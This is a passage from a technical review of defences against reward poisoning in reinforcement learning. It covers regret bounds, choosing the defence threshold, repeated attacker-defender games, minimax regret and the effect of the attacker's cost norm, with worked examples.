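A larger $\alpha_1$ also lowers the true reward of the target action, so the undefended learner's regret grows too. In their June 2021 preprint, Banihashem and colleagues use this to bound the defence's regret in terms of the target policy's regret. They call regret "attack influence".

Write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi)$ for the regret of a policy and $\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)=\langle d_{s,a},\psi^\pi\rangle$ for its alignment with a binding pair. The main theorem requires the defence to be at least as well aligned as the target policy with every binding pair:

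$$\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_D)\ \ge\ \Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_\dagger)\quad\text{for every }(s,a)\in\Theta .$$

Under this condition, with $\hat\Delta=\hat\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\hat\rho^{\pi_D}$ for the gap between the two poisoned scores,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_D)\ \le\ \max\Big\{\hat\Delta,\ \ \frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}\big[\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\dagger)+\epsilon_\dagger\big]+\hat\Delta-\epsilon_\dagger\Big\}.$$

The number $\zeta$ compares how much better aligned than the defence a policy could be with how much better aligned the defence is than the target:

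$$\zeta=\max_{(s,a)\in\Theta,\ \pi}\ \frac{\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi)-\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_D)}{\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_D)-\Gamma_{s,a}(\pi_\dagger)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the deterministic policies. If the denominator is zero for some pair, the factor $\zeta/(1+\zeta)$ counts as 1. If there are no binding pairs, $\zeta$ is zero.

The proof tracks how much each policy's true score exceeds its poisoned score, $G(\pi)=\rho^\pi-\hat\rho^\pi$, which is the sum of its alignments weighted by the $\alpha_{s,a}$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best deterministic policy under the true reward. By the definition of $\zeta$, its alignment with each binding pair exceeds the defence's by at most $\zeta$ times the defence's lead over the target. Multiplying by $\alpha_{s,a}$ and adding up the pairs gives

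$$G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_D)\ \le\ \zeta\,\big[G(\pi_D)-G(\pi_\dagger)\big].$$

Adding $\zeta\,[G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_D)]$ to both sides and dividing by $1+\zeta$ gives

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_D)\ \le\ \frac{\zeta}{1+\zeta}\,\big[G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_\dagger)\big].$$

Each side is now a regret plus a difference between poisoned scores. The target policy scores at least $\epsilon_\dagger$ higher than $\pi^*$ under the poisoned reward, and substituting this gives the second expression in the bound. The first expression, $\hat\Delta$, applies when the target policy is the best policy.

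In the seven-action example, the defence's alignments are 0, the target's are −1, and the highest possible alignment is 1, so $\zeta=1$ and the factor is one half. The poisoned gap is $8-22/3=2/3$. The bound is therefore

$$\tfrac12(7+1)+\tfrac23-1\approx 3.67,$$

compared with an actual regret of 2.67 and a regret of 7 without the defence. The bound is 1 too high because the attacker also pushed down $a_7$. That required an extra increase of 2 in the reward of $a_4$, which raised the target's regret by 2 and did not affect the defence's. Half of this increase enters the bound. If the true rewards had been 10, 5 and 7, so that the attacker had to push down only $a_1$, the bound and the actual regret would both have been 2.67.

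In the chain, the target's alignment is −0.43, the defence's is 0 and the highest is 0.30, so the factor is about 0.41. The bound is 0.33, the actual regret is 0.31, and the regret without the defence is 0.76. Two small examples do not show that the bound is usually this close to the actual regret. The defender also cannot compute the bound, because the target policy's regret depends on the unknown true reward. The defender therefore knows that the defence removes a certain share of the damage, but not how much damage remains.

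### The best factor is one half

If actions do not affect the next state, the factor is at most one half in every environment. The poisoned gap is then also easy to bound. In state $s$, a binding action's reward trails the target's by $\epsilon_\dagger/\mu(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time spent in the state. Playing binding actions there thus costs at most $\epsilon_\dagger$ in score, and the total over all states is at most $|S|\epsilon_\dagger$. The bound becomes

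$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_D)\le\max\Big\{|S|\,\epsilon_\dagger,\ \ \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\dagger)+\tfrac{2|S|-1}{2}\,\epsilon_\dagger\Big\}.$$

The bound can be weak because of the term that depends on the number of states. With 18 states and a margin of 0.1, it is lower than the undefended learner's regret only if that regret is above 3.5.

Banihashem and colleagues also prove that no defence can improve on the factor of one half in general. Consider a single state with a target action whose poisoned reward is $\epsilon_\dagger$ and $k$ other actions whose poisoned reward is 0. Any policy plays at least one of those $k$ actions with probability at most $1/k$. Suppose the true reward is $\eta$ for that action, $\epsilon_\dagger-\eta$ for the target action, and 0 for the rest. These rewards are in the consistent set for every $\eta\ge0$. When $\eta$ is large, the target policy's regret is $2\eta-\epsilon_\dagger$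 and the defender's is at least $(1-1/k)\eta$. The defender's regret is therefore at least 45% of the target policy's when $k=10$, and this bound approaches half as $k$ grows.

Banihashem and colleagues extend the result to environments where actions have a small effect on the next state. Let $\beta$ be the largest change that any one-step deviation causes in the share of time spent in any state, and let $\mu_{\min}$ be the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If $x=\beta/\mu_{\min}^2$ is at most 1, the alignment condition holds and the factor is at most $(1+2x)/(2+x)$. This bound rises from one half at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, where it no longer guarantees any improvement.

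Most environments with more than a few states cannot meet this requirement. The smallest share of time, $\mu_{\min}$, is at most $1/|S|$, so in an 18-state environment no single change of action may shift any state's share by more than about 0.3 percentage points. In the chain, $\beta$ is at least 0.56 and $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.033, so $x$ is above 500. The chain still satisfies the alignment condition, so a defender should check the alignments directly, which takes little extra computation once the defence policy is known.

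### When the defence can do worse than no defence

The alignment condition can fail. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if the defence is less aligned than the target with even one binding pair, then for any chosen amount, some candidate in the consistent set makes the defence worse than the target policy by at least that much. The proof sets $\alpha$ to zero for all the other pairs, so the target's lead over the defence is at least the remaining $\alpha$ times the difference between their alignments with that pair. This $\alpha$ has no upper limit. For example, if the target's alignment with the pair is 0.06 and the defence's is 0.02, a candidate with $\alpha=100$ puts the target at least 4 points ahead.

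The defence's alignments are never negative, so the target can be better aligned with a pair only if its alignment there is positive. If none of the target's alignments were negative, the linear program would choose the target itself. The condition can therefore fail only when the target has a positive alignment with one binding pair and a negative alignment with another. The defence then gives up some alignment with the first pair to protect against candidates where the second matters.

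The certificate still holds in these cases, but under the bad candidate the target policy's true score has risen by more than the defence's. The defender is still guaranteed a minimum true score, but not an improvement over the undefended learner.

The main text of the 2023 journal version omits the relative bounds. In that version, Banihashem and colleagues analyse other ways the attacker might measure the size of the change to the rewards, and they suggest regret as a topic for future research. The preprint's proofs still apply because both versions use the same attacker model, in which the attacker minimises Euclidean distance.

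### The cost when nobody altered the rewards

If nobody altered the rewards, the policy that looks like the attacker's target is the best policy, and any departure from it lowers performance. The loss is $\hat\Delta$, which the defender can compute.

Suppose there is one state, and $k$ actions tie for second place, trailing the best action by $\epsilon$. If the defender treats them as binding, the defence plays all $k+1$ actions equally often and loses $\epsilon$ whenever it plays one of the $k$. Its expected loss is

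$$\frac{k}{k+1}\,\epsilon,$$

which is always less than the gap itself. In the seven-action example, suppose the attacker wanted $a_1$, which was already the best action by a margin of 1. The attacker would have no reason to change anything. The defender would receive a table with 10 for $a_1$ and 9 for $a_7$, and a defender who allowed for margins of up to 2 would treat $a_7$ as binding. The defence would choose between the two at random and earn 9.5 instead of 10, a loss of one half. If the runner-up had trailed by more than the margin the defender allowed for, no action would be binding and the loss would be zero.

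Losses in different states add up. When actions do not affect the next state, each state with $k$ binding actions adds $k\epsilon/(k+1)$ to the loss, however rarely the learner visits it, because a binding action in a rarely visited state trails the target action by more reward. Twenty states with one binding action each would produce a loss of $10\epsilon$. An unaltered table should rarely have such ties unless its rewards follow a regular pattern, since all the gaps in score would have to be equal.

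The defence can therefore give up some performance when the rewards are genuine in exchange for a larger gain when they are poisoned. In the chain, the defender loses 0.08 if the listed rewards are genuine and gains 0.45 over the undefended learner under the actual attack. In the seven-action example with the poisoned table, the loss is 0.67 and the gain is 4.33.

### Whether to maximise the lowest score

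An alternative is minimax regret, which chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to planners who know only that the true rewards lie in some set. They argue that maximising the lowest score leads to conservative policies, because the planner prepares for the worst rewards in the set even if every policy would do badly under them. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a reward table only if another policy would have done better under that table.

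Their method requires a bounded set of rewards, which rules out the full consistent set. A cap on the size of each $\alpha$ is enough to meet this requirement. With a cap of 5 in the seven-action example, the criteria lead to different choices:

| Policy | Lowest true score | Largest regret | Regret if nobody altered the table | Regret under the actual true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_4$ (target) | −2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
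| $a_1$, $a_4$, $a_7$ equally (worst-case defence) | 7.33 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| $a_1$, $a_7$ equally (minimax regret) | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always $a_1$ | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The minimax-regret policy drops the target action and splits its choices between the two actions that the attacker may have pushed down. Its guaranteed score is a third of a point lower than the worst-case defence's, but under the actual rewards it earns 9.5 instead of 7.33. The criterion needs a cap, but the defender doesn't have to know it precisely, because the same policy is optimal for any cap of 2 or more. In the chain, minimax regret needs no cap and selects the policy that is best under the actual rewards.

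These examples favour minimax regret, but the attacker made large changes in both. If the observed table were genuine, the minimax-regret policy would lose 1 in the seven-action example and 0.14 in the chain, compared with 0.67 and 0.08 for the worst-case defence. Its guaranteed score is also lower in both. A defender who must stay above some minimum, for example because a budget cannot run out, has good reason to prefer the worst-case defence.

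Regan and Boutilier tested the two criteria on 20 random environments with 10 states and 5 actions each. Their planner asked a user whether particular rewards exceeded some threshold and chose a new policy after each answer. The minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret than the policies that maximised the lowest score. This is only indirect evidence for the poisoning problem, because the true rewards came from a uniform distribution, with no attacker involved. Part of the minimax-regret advantage also came from asking more useful questions, which a defender with a fixed table cannot do.

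Minimax regret is also harder to compute. Regan and Boutilier start with a few reward tables and find the policy whose largest regret over them is smallest. They then search the whole set for the table that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list, and repeat until the largest regret stops rising. Each search is an optimisation with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small environments. Letting those variables take fractional values made it much faster, with an average error well under 10%. Kim's *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes the general problem as intractable and proposes a faster way to list the policies that are optimal for some reward table.

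Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, solve the minimax regret problem exactly by dynamic programming when the uncertainties are independent between states, and trade accuracy against computing time when they are not. Poisoned rewards usually aren't independent, because a single $\alpha$ changes the candidate rewards in several states at once. The worst-case defence, by contrast, needs only one linear program.

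A defender who can assign probabilities to the candidates has a much simpler task. Since a score is linear in the reward, the policy with the highest expected score is the best policy for the average reward table, and an ordinary planning algorithm finds it. In the seven-action example, suppose the defender thinks an attacker would, on average, have cut $a_1$ and $a_7$ by 2.5 each and raised $a_4$ by 5. If the probability of an attack is $q$, the expected rewards are $7+2.5q$ for $a_1$ and $a_7$ and $8-5q$ for $a_4$. The defender should prefer $a_1$ or $a_7$ to $a_4$ once $q$ exceeds $2/15$, or about 13%.

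With such a prior, the defender has no reason to mix the three actions equally. Their true rewards add up to 22 under every candidate, so at least one of them always has an expected reward of $22/3$ or more. Mixing helps a defender who cannot tell which one that is. However, a poor prior can undo the protection. If the defender in this example put the probability of an attack at 10%, $a_4$ would have an expected reward of 7.5 and the others 7.25, so the learner would play $a_4$ and earn 3.

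## When the defender does not know how large a margin the attacker chose

The derivation so far assumed that the defender knows the attack margin $\epsilon_\dagger$, but the attacker chooses it and has no reason to disclose it. Banihashem and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper limit, the defence parameter $\epsilon_D$. The consistent set then holds every true reward from which an attacker with some margin between 0 and $\epsilon_D$ would have produced the observed table. If the attacker minimises Euclidean distance, allowing this range of margins adds no candidates and so does not lower the guarantee, because the defender can work out the margin from the poisoned table.

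### Reading the margin off the table

The defender can compute how far the target policy leads its closest one-step deviation under the poisoned reward:

$$\hat\epsilon=\min_{s,\,a\neq\pi_\dagger(s)}\big[\hat\rho^{\pi_\dagger}-\hat\rho^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}}\big].$$

If the attacker changed any reward, $\hat\epsilon$ equals $\epsilon_\dagger$. The attack makes every gap at least $\epsilon_\dagger$. If every gap were strictly larger, no pair would be binding, every multiplier in the KKT conditions would be zero, and the first condition would reduce to $\hat R=R$, so the attacker would have changed nothing. Intuitively, an attacker with every gap larger than $\epsilon_\dagger$ could have moved the table part of the way back towards $R$, changing the rewards less while still meeting the margin. The defender reads a margin of $8-7=1$ in the seven-action example and $0.11-0.01=0.10$ in the four-state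 chain.

A defender who knows only $\epsilon_D$ can rule out any margin above $\hat\epsilon$, because an attacker using one would have pushed the closest deviation further down. If the margin was below $\hat\epsilon$, no pair would be binding, so the only true reward that fits is $\hat R$ itself. A margin of exactly $\hat\epsilon$ gives the usual consistent set, which already contains $\hat R$. So if $\epsilon_D\ge\hat\epsilon$, the defender has the same candidates as if the margin were known to be $\hat\epsilon$, even if $\epsilon_D$ is infinite. If $\epsilon_D<\hat\epsilon$, the only candidate is $\hat R$.

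The defence parameter $\epsilon_D$ therefore works as a threshold, and only one step of the procedure changes. The defender computes $\hat\epsilon$. If it is at most $\epsilon_D$, the defender treats the pairs with a gap of $\hat\epsilon$ as binding and solves the linear program. Otherwise the defender adopts the best policy for the listed rewards. The method needs an exact reward table, because random noise breaks the ties that identify the binding pairs.

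### Setting the threshold too high or too low

| What happened to the rewards | Threshold | Policy the defence returns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker changed them | $\epsilon_D\ge\epsilon_\dagger$ | Same as with a known margin | The certificate holds |
| Nobody changed them | $\epsilon_D<\hat\epsilon$ | The policy that looks best | No loss, since it is the best |
| Nobody changed them | $\epsilon_D\ge\hat\epsilon$ | Usually a hedged policy | Some loss |
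| The attacker changed them | $\epsilon_D<\epsilon_\dagger$ | The target policy | No protection |

In the last row, the defender loses all protection at once rather than gradually. In the seven-action example, a defender with $\epsilon_D=1$ mixes three actions and earns 7.33, but lowering $\epsilon_D$ to 0.99 makes it always play $a_4$ and earn 3. The certificate also fails, because the defender believes that $\hat R$ is the only possible true reward and so takes the poisoned score of 8 as guaranteed.

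The defender loses nothing by overestimating the margin if the rewards were poisoned, or by underestimating it if they were genuine. The defender can compute the smallest gap in the observed table, $\hat\epsilon$, but cannot tell whether the table was poisoned, because every genuine table with a unique best policy also has a smallest gap and looks like an attack with that margin. Choosing $\epsilon_D$ therefore means deciding how large the smallest gap must be before the defender trusts the table. A defender with $\epsilon_D=\infty$ hedges on every table. This loses little when the gaps are small, but on a genuine table where the best action has reward 100 and the next has reward 9, the defender would split its choices evenly between them and average 54.5.

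### Navigation and grid world

Banihashem and colleagues tested the threshold in two environments, varying the attack margin and the defence parameter between 0.1 and 0.9. The navigation environment has nine states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The reward per step is −2.5 in states $s_0$ to $s_3$, 1 in $s_4$ and $s_5$, and 0 in the other three. Each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. The target policy has a true score of −0.26, and the best policy scores 0.45.

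The other environment is the 18-state grid world adapted from Ma and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9. Most steps give a reward of −1, a step towards one of the grey cells gives −10, and reaching the goal gives 2, after which the learner receives no more reward. The best policy goes around the grey cells and scores −0.70, while the target policy goes through them and scores −1.75.

In both environments the defence scored well above the target policy whenever $\epsilon_D$ was at least as large as the attack margin. For all other combinations, the theory already implies that the defence returns the target policy, which scores −0.26 or −1.75. The theory also implies that, for a given attack margin, every $\epsilon_D$ at least that large gives the same score. The experiment confirms that the defence helps in environments with more structure than the chain. It cannot show which threshold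 a defender should choose, because the attacker changed the rewards in every run.

### An attacker who responds to the threshold

Banihashem and colleagues point out that an attacker who can guess $\epsilon_D$ can choose a larger margin, at a higher attack cost. The increase is modest in the seven-action example, where the minimum attack cost is 6.2 for a margin of 1, 7.0 for a margin of 2 and 7.8 for a margin of 3. An attacker facing $\epsilon_D=1$ can therefore defeat the defense by doubling the margin, which raises the attack cost by 13%. The 2021 preprint and the journal version both leave the resulting game between attacker and defender to future work.

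Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, study a version in which the two sides meet repeatedly. The states, actions, transitions and target policy stay fixed over $T$ rounds, while the true reward $R_t$ can change. Each side picks from a finite list of parameters. A round $t$ runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a margin $\epsilon_t$ and the defender draws a defence parameter $\theta_t$, simultaneously, each from its own current probability distribution.
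2. The environment sets $R_t$. The attacker sees it and produces the poisoned table $\hat R_t$.
3. The defender sees $\hat R_t$ and computes a policy $\pi_t$ from it, using $\theta_t$ and its knowledge of how the attack works.
4. The attacker learns $\pi_t$, $\theta_t$ and the distribution from which the defender drew $\theta_t$. The defender learns only the true score of $\pi_t$.
5. Both sides update their distributions.

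The attacker has no budget. Its loss in a round is proportional to the distance between $\pi_t$ and the target policy plus a weight $\lambda$ times the Euclidean size of the change to the rewards. It lowers this loss over time with a no-regret algorithm, whose average shortfall against its best fixed choice goes to zero.

Nika and colleagues measure the defender in a similar way, by its regret against the best single parameter in hindsight:

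$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\max_\theta\sum_{t=1}^T\rho\big(D(\hat R_t,\theta),R_t\big)-\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\rho(\pi_t,R_t).$$

Here $D(\hat R_t,\theta)$ is the policy that the defence returns for parameter $\theta$, and $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the score of $\pi$ under $R$. This regret differs from a policy's regret against the best policy, because even the best parameter usually gives a suboptimal policy. The benchmark also replays the margins that the attacker actually chose, whereas an attacker facing one fixed parameter throughout would have learned it and chosen other margins. Low regret therefore shows that the defender did well against the attacks it met, not that it did as well as any fixed defender could have done.

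### Learning the parameter from scores alone

If the true rewards can follow any sequence, the defender can treat each parameter as a slot machine and its true score as the payout. The algorithm that Nika and colleagues call Exp3-DARP does this with Exp3, a standard method for choosing among options when one sees only the payout of the chosen option. With $D$ parameters, each starts with a weight $w(\theta)=1$, and the defender draws $\theta$ with probability

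$$p(\theta)=(1-\eta)\frac{w(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}w(\theta')}+\frac{\eta}{D}.$$

The small constant $\eta$ makes the defender keep trying every parameter. After the round, the defender divides the observed score by $p(\theta_t)$, multiplies the result by $\eta/D$, and multiplies the chosen parameter's weight by the exponential of that number. Dividing by the probability makes up for the defender trying some parameters rarely. A parameter drawn 5% of the time is credited with 20 times its score when it is drawn, so on average each parameter's credit equals its score.

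With scores between 0 and 1 and a suitable $\eta$, the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$. For $D = 20$ parameters and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, that is about 770 up to a constant factor, or 0.08 per round. The per-round figure halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. Without the defence, a learner that ignored the poisoned tables and treated each of the 512 deterministic policies in the navigation environment as a separate bandit arm would have a regret of up to about 5,650 by the same bound, or 0.57 per round.

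No algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ growth in general. The proof uses one state with two actions and an attack that always produces the same table, with 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. The table therefore contains no information, and choosing the parameter amounts to choosing an action. If one action pays out more often than the other by order $1/\sqrt T$, the defender cannot reliably find out which within $T$ rounds. It loses about $1/\sqrt T$ in a fixed share of the rounds, for a total of order $\sqrt T$. The limit remains even if the defender sees the full true reward and the attacker's distribution after each round. For example, if one action always pays one half and the other pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip, every strategy earns $T/2$ in expectation, but the better action in hindsight earns about $\sqrt T$ more by chance.

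Nika and colleagues allow any attack that a parameter controls, and an attack in this class can hide everything from the defender. The proof uses such an attack instead of the one that changes the rewards least, which would leave its margin visible in the poisoned reward table.

### Faster learning when the environment is random

The second algorithm, OMDUCB-DARP, needs stronger assumptions. The true rewards must be independent draws from one distribution, and after each round the defender must see all of $R_t$ and the distribution from which the attacker drew its margin. Since the defender also knows how the attack works, it can compute how the attack would have changed $R_t$ under each margin and how each parameter would have performed in response. It averages these results into a table with one row per margin and one column per parameter, and includes an allowance for sampling error that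 shrinks as rounds accumulate.

To update its own distribution, the defender weights the rows by the attacker's latest distribution, which serves as a guess at the next one, and moves probability towards the parameters with the lowest expected cost. A penalty keeps each new distribution close to the previous one. The guess is good if the attacker changes its behaviour slowly, and the regret bound contains the sum of the squared changes in the attacker's distribution from round to round. Nika and colleagues derive three rates from it, with logarithmic factors left out of the two powers of $T$:

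| How the attacker chooses margins | Regret grows as | At $T=10{,}000$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one margin | $\log T$ | 9 |
| Hedge, which weights each margin exponentially by its past cost | $T^{1/4}$ | 10 |
| A method with the "regret bounded by variation in utilities" property, such as optimistic mirror descent | $T^{1/3}$ | 22 |

For comparison, $\sqrt T$ is 100. Methods in the last row also predict the opponent's next move, which makes them harder to exploit. In the proof for the two adaptive attackers, both sides use the same learning rate, which shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. A defender controls only its own rate, so these results apply to an attacker who happens to learn slowly. Against an unknown attacker, Nika and colleagues recommend Exp3-DARP.

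### Defences that ignore how the attack works

Nika and colleagues show that a defender who sees true rewards after the fact and learns from them directly, without reasoning about the attack, can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$.

Suppose first that the defender ignores the poisoned table and learns only from past true rewards. In a state with two actions, a fair coin flip each round determines which action has reward 1 and which has reward 0. Past rewards don't help predict the next ones, so this defender gets a total reward of $T/2$ on average. A defender who reads the tables gets $T$ if nobody alters them.

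A defender who uses both the table and the history, but does not know the form of the attack, does better but can still fail. Suppose the true rewards of three actions are either $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$ or $(0.5, 0.3, 0.7)$ with equal probability, and an attacker with two attack methods turns both into $(0.5, 0.7, 0.3)$. This defender knows that the table is false but not which true rewards lie behind it. Always choosing the first action earns 0.6 per round on average, while a defender who knows which method was used can earn 0.7. (For a defender who picks the first or third action at random, the loss works out to 0.15 per round, though the paper prints 0.55.) Either way, the loss grows linearly with the number of rounds, but the benchmark is demanding because it assumes a defender who is told each round which method the attacker used. Exp3-DARP also takes the attack method as an input, so the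 example shows a limit of the proposed algorithms too.

### The three experiments

Nika and colleagues ran both algorithms in the seven-action, navigation and grid environments. The attacker used the minimum-change attack with $\lambda=0.01$, which makes it nearly indifferent to how much it changes the rewards. Both sides chose their margins from 20 values, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The true rewards changed from round to round.

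Over 10,000 rounds of adversarially chosen rewards, the regret of Exp3-DARP levelled off in all three environments, while the regret of an undefended learner and of a defender who always used 0.5 grew linearly. In navigation, the experimenters also ran Exp3 directly on the 512 policies, and its regret began to level off only very late. They did not try this in the grid world, which has too many policies, or in the seven-action environment, where the task would have been easy. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, OMDUCB-DARP settled within 100 rounds in the first two environments and after about 30 in the grid world.

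The failure of the fixed parameter 0.5 follows from the threshold, since an attacker who learns it will choose a margin above 0.5. But the experiments omit the most natural baseline, a defender who always plays 0.95. If the defence treats its parameter as an upper limit, this defender covers every margin on the attacker's list and gets the same policy as one who knows the margin in every round where the attacker altered the table. It needs no feedback or learning. A defender could also read $\hat\epsilon$ from the table, but the game requires it to choose its parameter before seeing the table. Learning would still be useful if some tables were altered and others genuine, because a high parameter reduces performance in the genuine rounds.

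Nika and colleagues' findings on overestimates are also hard to reconcile with the theory. For the seven actions they find that any parameter at or above the margin works well, as expected. For navigation they write that overestimating is suboptimal, although the theorem of Banihashem and colleagues gives the same policy for every sufficient value. Unlike the defence in the theorem, the repeated game's defence, as written, assumes a margin of exactly $\theta$, and no true reward fits an overestimate. This does not explain the discrepancy, because it would affect the seven actions too. Nika and colleagues also describe the navigation defence as near-optimal for almost all pairs of parameters, but in 190 of the 400 pairs the defence parameter is below the margin, and in theory the defence then returns the target policy.

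### Whether the defender ever learns its true score

The repeated game relaxes the assumption that the defender never sees the true reward. Exp3-DARP needs the true score of each policy after the fact, and OMDUCB-DARP needs the whole true reward table. These requirements can be reasonable when an attacker controls only the training data. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example of reward poisoning. A company that trained a policy there could measure the policy's real results when using it. But it would have to use a policy of uncertain quality in every round, and the Exp3-DARP experiments ran for 10,000 rounds.

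A defender with such feedback can use it more directly, to detect an attack. The defender can compute the poisoned score of its own policy, so a different true score proves that somebody altered the table. In the seven-action example, always playing $a_4$ would expose the attack at once, because its true score is 3 and its poisoned score is 8. The worst-case defence policy would not expose it, because its true and poisoned scores are equal there, as they are in the chain. In these environments, a defender who always follows the worst-case defence policy gets no evidence about whether it needs to, and has to follow the suspicious policy occasionally to find out.

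The feedback helps little if the attacker can alter it too. Suppose the attacker leaves the reported score alone whenever the defender picks a parameter that returns the target policy, and otherwise reports a score at least 0.1 below what the target policy would have earned. Exp3 keeps its regret on the reported scores to order $\sqrt T$, and each round with a parameter that does not return the target policy adds at least 0.1 to that regret. The defender therefore picks protective parameters in at most order $\sqrt T$ rounds, and the attacker has to falsify the scores only in those rounds.

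Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for learners that act over a fixed number of steps per episode, in environments where rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Their attacker also leaves the target policy's own rewards alone and alters the rest. They compute the largest Q-value margin $\epsilon^*$ that such an attacker can reach while the rewards stay bounded. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner to the target policy with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, then for some standard learners every successful attack requires total corruption proportional to the number of episodes. Falsified scores are limited in a similar way, because if the target policy's true score is already at the bottom of the permitted range, the attacker cannot report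 lower scores for the other policies. The theorem assumes a fixed environment and does not cover a defender choosing among defence parameters, but it gives no reason to expect that a no-regret algorithm alone protects against corrupted feedback.

### When the defender commits first

In the repeated game, the attacker and defender move at the same time. Nika and colleagues suggest studying a Stackelberg game next, in which the defender first commits to a parameter and the attacker then chooses the margin that suits it best.

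The seven-action example shows how one-sided this can be. The cost in the experiments measures the distance between two policies as the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. The target policy is $4/3$ away from the equal mixture of three actions that the defence plays. With $\lambda=0.01$, an attacker who accepts the mixture and chooses a tiny margin has a total cost of about 1.39, up to the common scaling factor. An attacker who exceeds $\epsilon_D$ has a cost of only 0.01 per unit of change, so exceeding it is worthwhile until the change reaches about 139, which corresponds to a margin of about 147. A threshold of 10 or even 100 would therefore not deter this attacker. The defender would need a threshold above 147 and, because the true rewards lie between 1 and 10, would then hedge on practically every genuine table.

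Known bounds on the rewards would help the defender choose $\epsilon_D$. If the defender knows that every entry in the table lies between 0 and 10, no margin in a one-state environment can exceed 10, so $\epsilon_D=10$ covers every possible margin. But such bounds would also constrain the attacker's optimisation problem, so the defender would have to derive the consistent set again.

The closest later work, *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), models defence as a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a policy, and the attacker then interferes while the policy runs by altering states, observations, actions or rewards in ways that avoid detection. Finding the best defence is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it, but the problem becomes tractable for policies without memory if the attacker can't alter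 observations. McMahan and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a defender to know the attacker's exact algorithm, and they list the defence of Banihashem and colleagues among those that need this knowledge. The attacker in McMahan and colleagues' game has no margin to choose, however, and no published work appears to analyse an attacker who sets the margin after seeing $\epsilon_D$.

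## When the defender does not know what the attacker was minimising

The derivation so far assumed that the attacker minimised Euclidean distance. Attackers can use other measures, and the candidate true rewards depend on which one. The usual family is the $\ell_p$ norms,

$$\lVert\hat R-R\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_{s,a}|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge1 .$$

When $p = 2$, the norm is Euclidean distance, and when $p = 1$, it is the sum of the absolute changes. As $p$ grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

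Published attacks measure the size of the edit differently. Ma and colleagues let the attacker choose the norm's exponent, Rakhsha and colleagues also state the attack for a general norm, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues sum the absolute changes. The choice affects how many rewards the attacker changes. In the maze where the smallest attack by Euclidean norm, at 2.64, changed many rewards, Ma and colleagues found that the smallest attack by absolute sum raises one reward by 3.27 and leaves the rest alone. They point out that such sparse attacks can be easier to carry out and harder to detect.

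In the journal version of their work, Banihashem and colleagues give the defender a class of possible cost functions and take the worst case over every cost in the class and every true reward that fits it. Their results hold whether the defender knows the attack margin or only an upper limit on it.

| What the defender knows about the cost | Can some policy guarantee a score? | Computing the best worst-case policy |
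|---|---|---|
| It may be constant | Never | Nothing to compute |
| It is the largest single change | Not for every poisoned table | NP-hard |
| It is an $\ell_p$ norm with unknown finite $p$ | Always | NP-hard |
| It is the sum of absolute changes | Always | Efficient |
| It is Euclidean distance | Always | One linear program |

If the cost is constant, the attacker does not care how much the edit changes the rewards. The attacker could have started from any true reward and picked $\hat R$ only because it makes the target policy win by the margin. Every reward table is then a candidate for the true reward, including tables that make any given policy's score arbitrarily low. The same holds if the class of possible costs contains a constant cost among many sensible ones, because the worst case is taken over the whole class.

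### When only the largest change counts

An attacker who minimises the largest single change does care about cost, but the poisoned table can still leave the defender with nothing. Banihashem and colleagues prove this with one state and four actions. The poisoned rewards are $\hat R=(1,0,0,0)$, the target is the first action, and the margin is 1. Consider the candidate

$$R=(1-x,\ x,\ -x,\ -x),\qquad x>0 .$$

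Under $R$ the target leads the second action by $1-2x$, and the attacker needs a lead of 1. The gap has to grow by $2x$, so at least one of the two rewards has to change by $x$ or more. Raising the target's reward by $x$ and lowering the second action's by $x$ closes the gap with a largest change of exactly $x$. The third and fourth actions already trail by enough, but the attacker minimises only the largest change, so it can also raise both of their rewards by $x$ without doing worse. The result is $(1,0,0,0)$, which makes $R$ a valid candidate for every $x$.

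A policy that plays the four actions with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_4$ has the true score

$$\pi_1+x\,(2\pi_2-1)$$

under this candidate. Unless the policy plays the second action at least half the time, the score falls without limit as $x$ grows. The same argument applies to the third and fourth actions, since the poisoned table treats all three alike. No policy can play each of three actions at least half the time, so no policy has a guarantee.

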